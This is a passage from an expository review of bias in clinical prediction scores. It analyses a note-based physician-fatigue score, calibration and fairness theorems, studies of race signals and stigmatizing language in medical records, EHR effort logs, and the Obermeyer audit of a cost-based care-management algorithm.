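Busy doctors wrote 120 of the 200 formulaic notes and 80 of the 200 detailed ones, so a model that uses only the wording scores formulaic notes 0.60 and detailed notes 0.40. Its AUC is 60%, about the same as the fatigue model's. Group A's notes average 0.52 and group B's average 0.48.

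The score is also miscalibrated. A formulaic note gets a score of 0.60 in either group, but busy doctors wrote 58.3% of such notes about group A and 62.5% of those about group B, so the score overstates workload for A and understates it for B.

This has to happen whenever scores differ and labels don't. Calibration within groups means that, among a group's notes with score $s$, the average label is $s$. Averaging over all of the group's notes gives

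$$\text{average label in the group} = \text{average score in the group}.$$

If a score is calibrated in both groups, its average in each group equals the average label, so the groups' average scores differ by as much as their average labels do. If the average scores differ but the average labels do not, the score must be miscalibrated in at least one group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) use the same step in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* to prove a theorem about scores for a yes-or-no label. The theorem covers three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people with a positive label get the same average score in each group, and so do people with a negative label. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal rates of positive labels. When groups differ on one condition, developers of other scores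 can cite the theorem to argue that they had to give something up. Developers of the fatigue score can't make that argument because, as far as anyone can tell, workload is the same across patient groups, so they didn't have to give up any of the conditions.

In practice, the miscalibration would be very hard to find. In the fatigue study, a rise of 0.1 in the score goes with about 0.04 more days worked, so the Black–White gap of 0.0112 predicts a workload difference of about 0.004 days. The study's estimate of the actual difference is uncertain by 0.034 days in either direction. An auditor who compared workloads at equal scores could easily conclude that nothing was wrong, because days worked are too coarse a measure for auditing this score by race.

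Overall accuracy is also a poor warning sign. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove that ordinary training tends to produce calibration within groups even when nobody asks for it. For squared error, the average miscalibration is at most four times the square root of the difference between the model's average loss and that of an ideal predictor that also knows each person's group. Because of the square root, a tiny loss of accuracy can accompany noticeable miscalibration. In the made-up department, giving the model each patient's group would reduce its squared error only from 0.2400 to 0.2396. Few developers would care about that improvement, but without the group, the score is off by 0.02 on average and the gap between groups is 0.04.

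Calibration would not make the score a good measure of fatigue either. A score of 0.5 for every note is calibrated in both groups and has no gap, but it is useless. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives a more worrying example, in which a bank scores loan applicants only by zip code. If Black and White applicants in the same zip code default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race. The bank could still use the scores to refuse nearly all Black applicants if those applicants live mostly in zip codes with high default rates.

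### Race as guessed from the text

A second short result shows what kind of text produces a gap. Let $S = E[Y \mid W]$ be the best possible prediction of the label, where $W$ can now be the whole text. Let $R$ be 1 for patients in group A and 0 for the others, and let $Q$ be the probability that a patient is in group A given the text, which is the best guess at race that anyone could make from the note. Then

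$$\mathrm{Cov}(S, R) = \mathrm{Cov}(S, Q) = \mathrm{Cov}(Y, Q).$$

The first equality holds because $S$ depends only on the text, and the average of $R$ among notes with the same text is $Q$. The second holds because $Q$ also depends only on the text, and the average of $Y$ among notes with the same text is $S$. If a share $p$ of patients are in group A, dividing the covariance by $p(1-p)$ gives the score gap.

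So the score gap by actual race equals the workload gap an analyst would find by estimating the chances of each patient's race from the note and weighting the labels by those chances. In the made-up department, a formulaic note has a 60% chance of being about a group A patient and a detailed one has a 40% chance. Weighting the labels by these chances gives average workloads of 0.52 and 0.48, the same 0.04 gap, even though the two groups' actual average workloads are identical.

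A gap appears only when the text gives partial clues to race and busy doctors' notes, whoever they are about, look more like notes about one group. If the text reveals nothing about race, $Q$ is the same for every note and cannot vary with workload. If it reveals race perfectly, $Q$ equals $R$, so the gap equals the label gap, which is zero. In the fatigue study, a heavy week makes notes about all patients read a little more like notes about Black and Hispanic patients. Doctors may write about those patients the way they write when tired, or those patients' problems may call for the same stock phrases that tired doctors use.

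*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) studies the reverse situation. US auto lenders may not ask applicants their race, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses, and a case built on such estimates led to a $98 million fine. Chen and colleagues prove that group averages weighted by estimated race differ from the true averages by a term that depends on how race and the outcome vary together among people with the same surname and address. Regulators want to eliminate this error, but the same kind of term accounts for the whole group gap in a text score whose label doesn't vary by race.

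The covariance result describes an ideal predictor, which actual models fall short of. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) trained models that predicted certain classes for some groups more often than the training data justified, mainly when a person's group was easier to recognize than the class. This need not contradict the claim that perfect knowledge of race removes the gap, because they were studying how models exaggerate differences already present in the labels. The fatigue model could be vulnerable too, since workload is hard to predict from a note and race may well be easier.

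### Adding race to the model

If the best predictor is given race as an extra feature, its average score in each group equals that group's average label. If workloads are equal across groups, the gap in average scores is then zero, whatever the notes are like. An ordinary logistic regression with an indicator for each group and no penalty on large weights also matches each group's average label on its training data. Hsu and colleagues could have nearly eliminated their racial gap by adding a few such indicators.

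In the made-up department, the new scores would be the shares in the table's fourth column. A formulaic note would get 0.583 if it was about a patient in group A and 0.625 if it was about a patient in group B. The new score is fair by all the usual tests. Both groups average 0.50, and the score is calibrated within each group. It also meets both of the balance conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues, since notes by busy doctors average 0.521 in each group and notes by rested doctors average 0.479.

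Suppose doctors in this department pay less attention to group A and therefore write more formulaic notes about those patients. The score with race included treats the extra formulaic notes as normal for group A and discounts them, so the averages no longer show the neglect even though it continues. If the extra notes instead come from simpler medical histories, discounting them corrects a mistake. The table is identical in both cases, so no calculation on these 400 notes can tell them apart.

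Khani and Liang describe a drawback of the adjustment for individuals. In their example with averages of 1 and 4, adding group membership brings each group's average error to zero, but two people with the same true value, one from each group, then get predictions 1.8 apart.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves a theorem about when the adjustment makes a score worse. Under the theorem, a model trained on a proxy label should leave out a feature if the prediction is linear in that feature and, given the model's other features, it pushes the label and the target in opposite directions. The paper's main example is a model trained on arrests to predict crime. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person is more likely to be arrested again but has probably committed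 fewer offenses, because heavier policing leads to more arrests per offense. If neighborhood itself has little effect on crime, adding it to the model improves the prediction of arrests and worsens the prediction of crime.

The same reasoning applies to the fatigue score. Among notes with the same wording, group A's are always associated with lower workload, because some of their formulaic language comes from something other than a busy week. If it comes from the patients, group A's notes are also associated with less true fatigue, and adding race as an input helps. If it comes from the doctors, group A's notes are associated with more true fatigue despite the lower workload, so adding race hurts.

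The gap may also come from both. In the one-number model, with bell-shaped variation within each group, the signs are opposite if the doctors' share of the gap is larger than fatigue's share of the variation in notes within a group. In the earlier table, fatigue's share is about 20% if patients dominate and about 90% if shocks dominate. So if patients dominate, adding race is sure to make the score a worse measure of fatigue once doctors account for more than about a fifth of the gap.

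Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that researchers can compute a feature's relationship with the label but usually have to assume its relationship with the target. For fatigue, this means assuming whether the doctor or the patient causes the gap.

A zero gap in a score can hide a problem even if race is not among the score's features, so it is no more conclusive than a positive gap. For example, if doctors write less attentively about group A, but that group's patients have unusual histories that fill their notes with detail, the gaps in $D$ and $X$ have opposite signs and can cancel.

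### What the validation checks test

Hsu and colleagues have evidence beyond the faulty step in the appendix. Their controls for physician, time and chief complaint, along with the language check, rule out or weaken several other explanations of the gap. In the outside checks, the score also rises with night shifts, irregular hours and patient load, and there is no obvious reason why a score made only of workload and patient traits would rise with all three.

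Those outside checks are decent evidence that $D$ is part of the score. They don't show how large a part, and they provide no evidence about the difference between groups, because they all hold the patient's demographics fixed. A regression that controls for race compares Black patients' notes with other Black patients' notes, and White patients' with other White patients'. Adding 0.05 to the score of every note about a Black patient would make the Black–White gap more than five times as large, but it would not change the coefficients for night shifts, irregular hours and patient load. The control for race absorbs any constant difference between groups, whatever its size or direction.

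The heart attack result has the same limitation because it also controls for demographics. In the appendix, the researchers propose judging the score by whether it correlates with patients' outcomes. But in their model, $X$ affects both the note and the outcome, so a patient's risk of a heart attack could produce the correlation.

A measure that works well for comparing notes within a group can therefore work badly for comparing groups. *Can Respondent-Level AI Measures Recover Individual and Group-Level Associations?* (2026) treats the two kinds of comparison separately for AI-derived measures of survey topics such as computer use and management responsibility. It compares the AI measures with people's survey answers, and cites Ludwig and colleagues, who show that researchers need such validation data to correct for a language model's errors. Fatigue has no equivalent of the survey answer,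 which makes comparisons between groups harder to test.

### Tests of the between-group difference

One test would compare the yield of heart attack testing between Black and White patients. If inattentive doctors cause Black patients' higher scores, and inattention does the same damage in both groups, Black and White patients with the same score and the same underlying risk should have the same yield. If the extra points come from the patients' histories, Black patients should have a higher yield than White patients with the same score. The researchers could also check whether yield falls equally steeply with the score within each group. If it falls only for White patients, the score doesn't measure the same thing in both groups.

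*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for a health cost score. It converts the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and compares the errors by race. The predictions underestimated the number by 0.65 more conditions for Black patients than for White patients, and the average patient had 1.35 conditions. That audit had a recorded health outcome for every patient, whereas the fatigue study has a test result for only 1,017 held-out visits. The fatigue study's estimate of risk would also have to come from something other than the note.

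It would also need more data. If Black patients make up about a fifth of the tests, as they do of visits, the yield coefficient for their group would have a standard error of roughly 0.28, larger than the overall coefficient of 0.27. Training the model several times, each time leaving out a different part of the data, would give a usable score for every visit and roughly halve the standard error. A clear answer would probably still require data from several hospitals.

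Doctors' schedules allow another test, which doesn't require outcome data. Busy and rested doctors see similar patients. If that is also true within each racial group, the patients' contribution to the racial gap should be the same in heavy and light weeks, so any widening in heavy weeks has to come from the doctors. A constant gap would not rule out a contribution from the doctors, because a doctor might be equally inattentive to some patients all week. The held-out set has roughly 11,500 notes from the two extreme workload groups, which should be enough to detect a change as large as the average Black–White gap.

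Comparing doctors with one another would be even more informative. If doctors on the same shifts see similar patients, the patients should contribute about equally to each doctor's gap, so large differences between doctors would have to come from how they write or how they treat people. Scoring all 129,228 visits would provide about 470 notes about Black patients and 1,080 about White patients per doctor, enough to estimate each doctor's gap to within about 0.11 standard deviations. That margin is almost as large as the average gap of 0.12, but sixty such estimates could show whether the gap is common to the whole department or concentrated among a few doctors. The main difficulty is that these doctors partly choose their patients, so the researchers would first have to repeat their comparison of patient characteristics for each doctor.

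## How notes differ by the patient's race and sex

A model can give two groups of patients different average scores only if its inputs differ between them. Hsu and colleagues do not report how notes about Black, Hispanic and White patients differ in wording, but other researchers have compared notes at other hospitals. Some train a model to predict the patient's race from the text, which measures how much racial information the notes contain. Others count how often clinicians use a particular kind of language for each group, such as words that cast doubt on what a patient says.

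### Guessing race from redacted notes

Adam and colleagues used nurses' notes on 28,032 patients at a Boston hospital and 29,807 at a New York one, all of whom had reported their race as Black or White. They first trained a model to predict race from single words, read through the words it relied on most, and deleted from the notes those that named a race, such as "African-American", "Creole" and "Caucasian". From the New York notes they also deleted neighborhoods, area codes and hospitals that could indicate race. They then combined each patient's redacted notes into one text and trained new models on these texts.

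The best model had an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC stayed above 0.7 among patients with diabetes, among patients with hypertension, and in each type of ward, so the result does not depend on one illness being more common in one group. Deleting only the common words about skin lowered the Boston AUC to 0.76, and deleting the 25 strongest words for each race lowered it to 0.73. The skin words therefore matter most, but the rest of the vocabulary still contains plenty of information about race, which a list of forbidden words could not remove.

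The fatigue model uses much less information about each patient. Its input is summary features of a single note, whereas the Boston patients had about 24 notes each and the New York patients about 119. Adam and colleagues also cite an earlier attempt to predict race from the Boston data that reached an AUC of only 0.62, which they attribute to merging all non-White patients into one category. That attempt predicted age easily, and also sex, as one would expect from notes full of "he" and "she". Yet the fatigue score barely differs by sex, so clues to a patient's group do not necessarily produce a gap in scores.

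Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the race of ten patients from redacted Boston notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses. They tended to guess White, so they correctly identified 70% of the White patients and 37% of the Black ones. The researchers conclude that models can detect race where human experts can't, which would make it hard for a physician to notice that a model was relying on race.

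The survey is weaker evidence for that comparison than it looks. The researchers chose four notes that their model had classified correctly, four that it had misclassified, and two that it was unsure about, so the model itself would score about 50% on them. The physicians also read one note per patient, while the most accurate models had every note from the stay. The physicians found the task very hard, but nobody has shown that a model would do better with the same material.

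### Illness, care and attitude

Some of the words that predict a patient's race describe illness. "Sickle", "asthma" and "hypertension" predict that a patient is Black, and "hypothyroidism" that a patient is White. Sickle cell anemia is much more common in Black patients, so even an unbiased nurse would write "sickle" more often about them. Other words describe the patient's life outside the hospital. In New York, "baptist" and "bible" predict that a patient is Black, and "kosher", "hebrew" and "russian" that a patient is White.

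Words about skin are harder to interpret. "Reddened", "pale" and "ecchymotic" (bruised) are among the strongest signs that a patient is White, although Adam and colleagues point out that there is no clinical reason for Black patients to bruise less. Nurses may be missing bruises and early pressure sores on darker skin, which few textbook pictures show. That would be a harmful difference in care, even without any difference in attitude. But inflamed dark skin may not look red, so a nurse who noticed the same sore on a Black patient might describe it in other words. Adam and colleagues say that their analysis cannot establish that nurses are missing anything. Someone would have to examine the patients' skin separately and compare the findings with the notes.

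The word "difficult", which points to Black patients in Boston, can describe a task or a person. A "difficult stick" is a patient whose veins are hard to get a needle into. Adam and colleagues treat that as fairly objective and are more concerned about "very difficult", which might be a judgment of the patient. They report the share of patients whose notes contain each phrase at least once:

| Phrase in the Boston notes | Black patients | White patients |
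|---|---|---|
| "difficult" | 27.9% | 24.9% |
| "difficult stick" | 2.40% | 1.09% |
| "difficult to arouse" | 1.91% | 1.92% |
| "very difficult" | 4.94% | 3.87% |
| "very difficult to" | 3.28% | 2.27% |

The last two rows weaken the concern. Every patient with "very difficult to" in the notes also has "very difficult", so subtracting one row from the other gives the patients whose notes contain only other uses of "very difficult". They make up 1.66% of Black patients and 1.60% of White patients. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from "very difficult to", which usually introduces a task, such as finding a pulse or understanding someone's speech. But "deal with" could also follow it, so the table doesn't completely rule out bias among the nurses.

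"Demanding" is more likely to reflect the nurse's attitude toward the patient. It appears in the New York notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients, and "very demanding" appears in those of 0.24% and 0.07%, respectively. The nurse may still be reporting a real dispute, perhaps one that began because staff had ignored the patient.

Notes also differ in how they refer to family. Among married women in Boston, nurses mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients, and "family members" for 14% and 22%, respectively. Perhaps nurses pay less attention to who a Black patient's visitors are, or fewer Black patients' husbands could visit during the day. In a related result, SciBERT, one of the models, sometimes changed its prediction from Black to White when the researchers added a sentence calling the patient's family loving and caring.

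### From biased treatment to biased recommendations

Adam and colleagues then used a simulation to show how a model could use this information harmfully. They took the real, redacted notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults and randomly assigned half of the patients an imaginary condition that called for treatment. In the simulation, doctors treated White patients with the condition more often than Black patients with it, for example 80% versus 70% of the time. A model then learned to use the notes and the condition to predict who would get the treatment.

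With a 10-point bias in treatment, the model was 3 points less likely to recommend treatment for Black patients, and with a 30-point bias, nearly 10 points less likely. The model had no direct access to race, and the groups had no other relevant difference because the researchers had assigned the condition at random. Only about a third of the bias carried over to the recommendations because the model could not perfectly infer race from the notes.

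Racial information in the notes can make a model more or less biased, depending on the label. Here, unlike with the fatigue score, the label itself differs by race, so the better the model can infer race, the more of the doctors' bias it reproduces. With a label that is equal across groups, such as days worked, inferring race perfectly would close the gap.

### Race in vital signs and lists of keywords

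Later studies have found racial information in much less detailed data. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) used heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen from intensive care units across the United States. They compared 844 Black patients with 844 White patients matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness, and their best model distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.74. For Hispanic and White patients, the AUC was 0.67.

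Much of the information came from the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Skin color affects its readings. A model given these readings along with heart and breathing rates had an AUC of 0.72. Replacing the oximeter readings with measurements taken through an arterial line lowered the AUC to 0.60. Part of the apparent difference between patients is therefore device error, which enters the notes when doctors copy the oximeter's readings into them.

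Davenport, Sirrianni and Chisolm (2024), in *Machine learning data sources in pediatric sleep research*, used only 178 words and phrases about sleep from the primary care notes of 44,244 children. Their model predicted race and ethnicity with an average AUC of 0.72. Notes about Black children had 41% lower odds of containing words about sleep quality than notes about White children, and 16% higher odds of containing words about daytime sleepiness. White children's notes tended to name specific problems that could lead to a referral, while other children's notes more often had broad descriptions such as irritability or napping.

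Davenport and colleagues worry that doctors are missing sleep problems in these children. That is plausible, but parents also decide what to bring up at a visit, and the study has no separate measure of how the children slept. As with bruises in the nurses' notes, a reader can't tell from the words alone whether the clinician missed a problem or there was none.

### Words of doubt and blame

A model that predicts race from clinical notes uses any differences between them, most of which have nothing to do with how clinicians regard their patients. Researchers who want to study attitudes usually start with a list of words that may reflect them. For *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, one of the largest such studies, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) searched 13 million notes by 12,027 clinicians at one health system. They looked for words that question a patient's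 honesty, such as "claims", "insists" and "malingering", or a patient's ability to give a reliable history, such as "poor historian". A language model trained on labeled excerpts then classified each use by its context, so that "He insists he has stopped drinking" counted as doubt but insisting on seeing a cardiologist did not.

Such language appeared in 0.82% of notes. The counts work out to about 1.1% of notes about Black patients and 0.7% of notes about White patients. After adjustment for insurance, department, some diagnoses and other factors, the odds were 29% higher for Black patients, which for language this rare means it appeared about 29% more often. The odds of phrases that support a patient's credibility, such as "good historian", were 18% lower for Black patients.

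The differences vary by group and by type of language. Notes about Asian patients had 15% lower odds of undermining language than notes about White patients, and 30% higher odds of supportive language. Clinicians questioned Hispanic patients' honesty less often but their ability to give a history more often, so the two differences canceled and there was no overall difference. Drug-seeking terms were less likely in notes about Black patients than in notes about everyone else, but every other category of doubting words was more likely.

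Before adjustment, the odds for Black patients were 55% higher, so the adjustments removed nearly half of the excess. For Hispanic patients, the adjustments changed the odds of language such as "poor historian" from 16% lower than for White patients to 20% higher. The study adjusted for substance use and severe mental illness but not for dementia or how ill the patient was that day, either of which can make it hard to give a clear medical history. It also did not compare notes by the same clinician, as the fatigue study did, so some of the difference could come from which clinicians see which patients.

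Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, found a much larger difference at a Chicago hospital. They searched the notes that doctors write when they first assess a patient for fifteen descriptors, including "refuse", "agitated" and "noncompliant". The odds that a patient's notes used at least one of them negatively were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (95% interval 1.99 to 3.24). Being Black was associated with 5.6 more negative notes per 100 patients. Sun and colleagues left out patients with dementia, and when they also left out those with psychiatric or substance use diagnoses, the odds ratio rose to 2.88.

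Those results make illness a less likely explanation, but they don't settle whose attitude the words reflect. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that "noncompliant" may describe a patient who could not afford the drugs or had reason to distrust the hospital. The note would then correctly record that the patient missed doses but give an unfair impression of why. Negative descriptors were also much less common in outpatient notes, and somewhat less common after March 2020. Sun and colleagues suggest that time pressure may push doctors toward stereotypes, which is close to the explanation Hsu and colleagues favor. However, Sun and colleagues found no significant interactions among their variables, so there is no sign that the racial difference was larger in the more hurried settings.

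Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, used a far broader definition of doubt. They counted any verb that attributes information to the patient, including "reports", "states" and "denies", on the theory that a doctor who writes that the patient "reports numbness" avoids vouching for it. Such verbs appeared in 71% of 54,936 hospital admission notes. The odds that a note contained one were 21% higher for Black patients than for White patients, and the difference did not depend on the patient's sex. If 70% of notes about White patients contain such a verb, about 74% of notes about Black patients would.

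"Denies chest pain" is the standard way for doctors to record that they asked about it, and most would be surprised to learn that the phrase casts doubt on the patient. These verbs also tend to appear in notes that record a patient's account of what happened, which someone arriving at the emergency department can give but someone admitted for planned surgery may not have. Lee and colleagues adjusted for many factors, but they do not list whether the admission was an emergency. If Black patients were more often admitted as emergencies, their notes would contain more of these verbs even if the doctors believed everything they said.

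The pattern does not hold everywhere. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* (Gogia, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched 15 million notes from New York City's public hospitals for openly hostile terms, such as "combative", "belligerent" and "difficult patient". At least one appeared in the notes of 4.7% of White patients, 4.1% of Black patients and 2.1% of Hispanic patients. After adjustment, White patients still had higher odds than Black patients, with odds ratios of 1.5 and 1.2. The last column of the table below compares Black with White patients, and its New York figure is calculated from these two published ratios.

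| Study | Language counted | How common it was | Odds ratio, Black vs. White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach and colleagues | Words that undermine credibility | 0.82% of notes | 1.29 |
| Sun and colleagues | Negative descriptors | 8.2% of patients | 2.54 |
| Lee and colleagues | Verbs that attribute information to the patient, and similar phrases | 71% of notes | 1.21 |
| Gogia and colleagues | Hostile terms | 0.6% of notes | about 0.8 |

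The New York result might reflect differences between the patients. Homelessness, addiction and chronic illness were all strongly associated with these terms, and the White patients who use a public hospital may be unusual in ways that the adjustments missed. Unmeasured differences could also have affected the other three studies, possibly in the opposite direction.

Estimates of how common stigmatizing language is depend almost entirely on how it is defined. Besides the figures in the table, *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found such language in 42.8% to 59.1% of several kinds of notes. Counting verbs like "reports" mostly measures a convention of medical writing. Counting only words like "malingering" comes closer to measuring the writer's attitude but misses subtler expressions of it.

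A clinician may have a reason for using even a plainly doubting word. *Home Health Care Clinicians' Use of Judgment Language* gives the example of a patient who "claims smoking cessation but ash tray still noted on night stand", where the nurse had seen the ashtray. To find bias, a researcher would need to compare how often clinicians doubt Black and White patients who give equally good grounds for doubt, and a count of doubting words doesn't include those grounds.

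The most useful fatigue-score result may be the one for Hispanic patients. Their fatigue gap is larger than the one for Black patients, yet Beach and colleagues found no overall excess of doubting language about them. The comparison is loose because the hospitals and years differ, but it suggests that the fatigue score reflects something other than open doubt.

### What word lists count in medical text

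General-purpose word lists like the ones in the fatigue study can misclassify words in medical text, for instance by counting "lying" as an anger word when a patient is lying in bed. Tests of similar lists show that such errors involve some of the most common words in medicine.

*Construct validity of six sentiment analysis methods* (Weissman, Ungar and colleagues, 2019) applied six programs that rate text as positive or negative to 793,725 notes on intensive care patients. One program counted "patient" as a positive word, as in "be patient", and the notes contained it 588,213 times. "Right" was also positive, though it usually meant the right side of the body. "Bs", which is negative in online product reviews, was short for breath sounds, bowel sounds or blood sugar. The six programs agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.09 between some of them.

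For four of the six programs, notes rated more positive went with a lower risk of the patient dying that day, even after adjustment for how ill the patient was. The ratings therefore contained some information, but this link is a problem for using them to study attitudes. If the tone of a note depends on how sick the patient is, two groups with different illnesses will have notes with different tones, whatever the doctors think of them.

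*Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* (Markowitz, 2022) applied LIWC, the program used in the fatigue study, to 1.8 million notes from the Boston hospital. Negative emotion words made up 1.41% of the words in notes about women and 1.39% in notes about men. Body words made up 1.86% in notes about women and 1.90% in notes about men. Markowitz concludes that physicians focus more on women's emotions and more on men's bodies. The differences are statistically clear because there are so many notes, but they are tiny. The average note had 271 words, so notes about women had about one extra negative emotion word per 18 notes. Sex and ethnicity together explained less than 0.1% of the variation in any of the six measures.

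In Markowitz's own examples, the program counts "pain" as a negative emotion word, even when a nurse is rating the pain of a surgical wound as five out of ten. In a report on a Black woman's heart tracing, it found eight words of "cognitive processing", which Markowitz takes as a sign that the physician had to work harder to understand the case. Three of the eight were "lead", the term for one of the tracing's electrical views of the heart.

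The direction of a difference is also hard to interpret. Markowitz found slightly fewer words of negative emotion in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients, and interprets this as neglect of Black patients' pain. Bilotta, Tonidandel and colleagues found more negative adjectives in notes about Black patients (*Examining Linguistic Differences in Electronic Health Records for Diverse Patients With Diabetes*, 2024), and also interpret this as a sign of bias. Markowitz argues that bias can raise a count for one group and lower it for another. That may be true, but counting negative words cannot test for bias if both higher and lower counts are treated as evidence of it.

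Bilotta and colleagues studied 12,905 outpatient notes about 1,562 patients. Besides the negative adjectives, notes about Black patients had more words from a "fear and disgust" list, which includes "abnormal", "distress" and "attack". Doctors also use these words to record medical facts, such as an abnormal test result or a past heart attack, presumably without expressing disgust. The analysis adjusted for age but not for how severe the diabetes was, so the difference could also arise if one group had more complications.

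The researchers asked 27 clinicians whether such words would indicate bias if doctors used them more for minority patients, and the average answer for negative adjectives was 8.6 out of 10. But the question's examples were words like "unkind" and "stupid". Clinicians might have answered differently if they had seen the words the program actually found in the notes.

One result from this study is relevant to the fatigue score. The physician who wrote the note accounted for about 41% of the variation in negative adjectives, and the patient accounted for 7%. Because physicians' writing habits differ so much, a small imbalance in which patients each physician sees could look like a difference in how doctors write about a group. Hsu and colleagues' control for the individual physician is therefore a strength of their design.

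The names of the word lists don't affect how well the fatigue model predicts workload, because a feature can help whether its words express anger or describe posture. The names matter when the researchers explain the score, for instance by saying that tired doctors sound more certain. They could check those explanations by having clinicians read a sample of the matched words in context. Sun and colleagues did this for 6,818 sentences, which kept them from counting phrases like "non-compliant balloon" as descriptions of a difficult patient.

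### Time and effort

If doctors pay less attention to some patients, the difference might show up in hospital computer logs as well as in the notes. These logs track what staff do in each patient's record, so researchers can use them to measure effort without interpreting the text.

The closest match to the fatigue study is *Benchmarking Emergency Physician EHR Time per Encounter* (Iscoe, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024), which measured how long 79 senior emergency physicians at three Yale departments spent in the electronic record for each of 35,187 patients. The median was 6.8 minutes. After adjustment for severity, main complaint and other factors, physicians spent 5 seconds less on Black patients than on White patients (95% interval from 10 seconds less to 1 second more) and 4 seconds less on Hispanic patients (12 seconds less to 3 seconds more). The difference between men and women was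 about 2 seconds. None of these differences was distinguishable from zero.

These intervals from the Yale data are narrow enough to rule out time differences close to the size of the fatigue score gaps, with both measured in standard deviations. The middle half of visits took between 3.7 and 11.3 minutes, so the standard deviation is roughly 5.6 minutes if the times follow a bell curve. Time differences as large as the fatigue score gaps would then be about 40 seconds for Black patients and more than a minute for Hispanic patients.

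Time is an imperfect measure of attention. A doctor can spend five minutes on stock phrases or on a careful account, and a patient with a long record needs more time to get the same care. The log also omits some of the doctors' work, including everything done by trainees. But if doctors were generally less engaged with Black and Hispanic patients, at least some of that difference would probably show in the time they spend.

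Physicians spent about 12 seconds longer on a 65-year-old patient than on a 25-year-old. This small difference is consistent with the lower fatigue scores of notes about older patients. Older patients' longer histories could explain both the extra time and the lower scores.

The pattern is different on inpatient wards. In *Differences in Health Professionals' Engagement With Electronic Health Records*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) counted every action staff took in the records of about 243,000 patients at two institutions, one in Nashville and one in Chicago, and divided each patient's total by the length of the stay. They then sorted patients into four levels of staff activity. Hispanic patients' odds of being at a higher level were 23% lower than White patients' in Nashville and 16% lower in Chicago. Black patients' odds were 7% lower in Nashville and 3% higher in Chicago.

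Hispanic patients also have the larger gap in the fatigue score, so this is the best outside support for the view that clinicians engage less with some groups. The support is indirect because the count includes everyone from doctors to the nurse who scans a barcode before giving a drug, so it partly reflects how much treatment the patient needed. Yan and colleagues adjusted for chronic conditions but not for the reason for admission. If more of one group's stays were for childbirth, for example, its records could have less activity per hour for reasons unrelated to clinicians' attention.

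Other rough measures of effort show little difference. In the vital-signs study, when Velichkovska and colleagues predicted race from how often staff took the measurements instead of from the readings, the AUC fell to 0.57. Bilotta and colleagues found that notes about Black patients were 21 words longer than notes about White patients, on a base of about 870 words, and notes about Hispanic patients were 16 words longer, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

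Length doesn't show whether a note treats the patient as an individual, a quality Hsu and colleagues suspect is missing from predictable notes. *Exploring the Patient's Lifeworld* comes closer by examining 570 hospital admission notes for language that personalizes the patient. Such language appeared for 160 of 233 Black patients (69%) and 106 of 167 White patients (63%). The unadjusted 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 points lower for Black patients to 15 points higher. At that hospital, at least, doctors do not seem to have written about Black patients in noticeably less personal terms, although an admission note has more room for personal detail than a 328-word note from a busy emergency department.

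## An audit of a deployed algorithm that predicted cost instead of health

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a commercial score that health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The score came from insurance records instead of notes. Unlike the fatigue study, which Ziad Obermeyer co-wrote four years later, the audit had a direct measure of its target, because the researchers could compare the score with the patients' diagnoses and laboratory results.

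### The care program and its score

Many US health systems run care management programs that offer patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients with the greatest needs, assuming these patients will benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

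The program in the study belonged to a large academic hospital. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrollment. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent information to their primary care doctor, who decided whether the program would help.

The audit covers 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. All had insurance, mostly commercial, and their average age was 51. The hospital scored patients every year, so the unit of analysis is the patient-year, with 11,929 for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. The researchers used self-reported race and counted patients who reported both Black and another race as Black.

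The algorithm's features came from the previous year's insurance claims. They included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs, but the developer had left out race. The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year, used as a proxy for health need.

Cost seemed a reasonable choice because sicker people usually cost more, insurers already record every payment, and the programs exist partly to save money. It was also standard in the industry. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

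### Sicker at the same score

At the 97th percentile of scores, where patients qualify automatically, Black patients were sicker on average than White patients, with 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8.

A count of conditions depends on doctors diagnosing and recording them, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared blood pressure and laboratory results. At equal scores, Black patients had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher and HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over the past few months, 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculate that these differences imply 7.6% and 30% higher mortality, respectively. Black patients also had worse kidney failure and anemia. These results are available only for patients who were tested.

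The score predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. Black patients went on to cost only slightly more than White patients with similar scores. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore close to calibrated within each group, and an auditor with only cost data would have cleared the algorithm.

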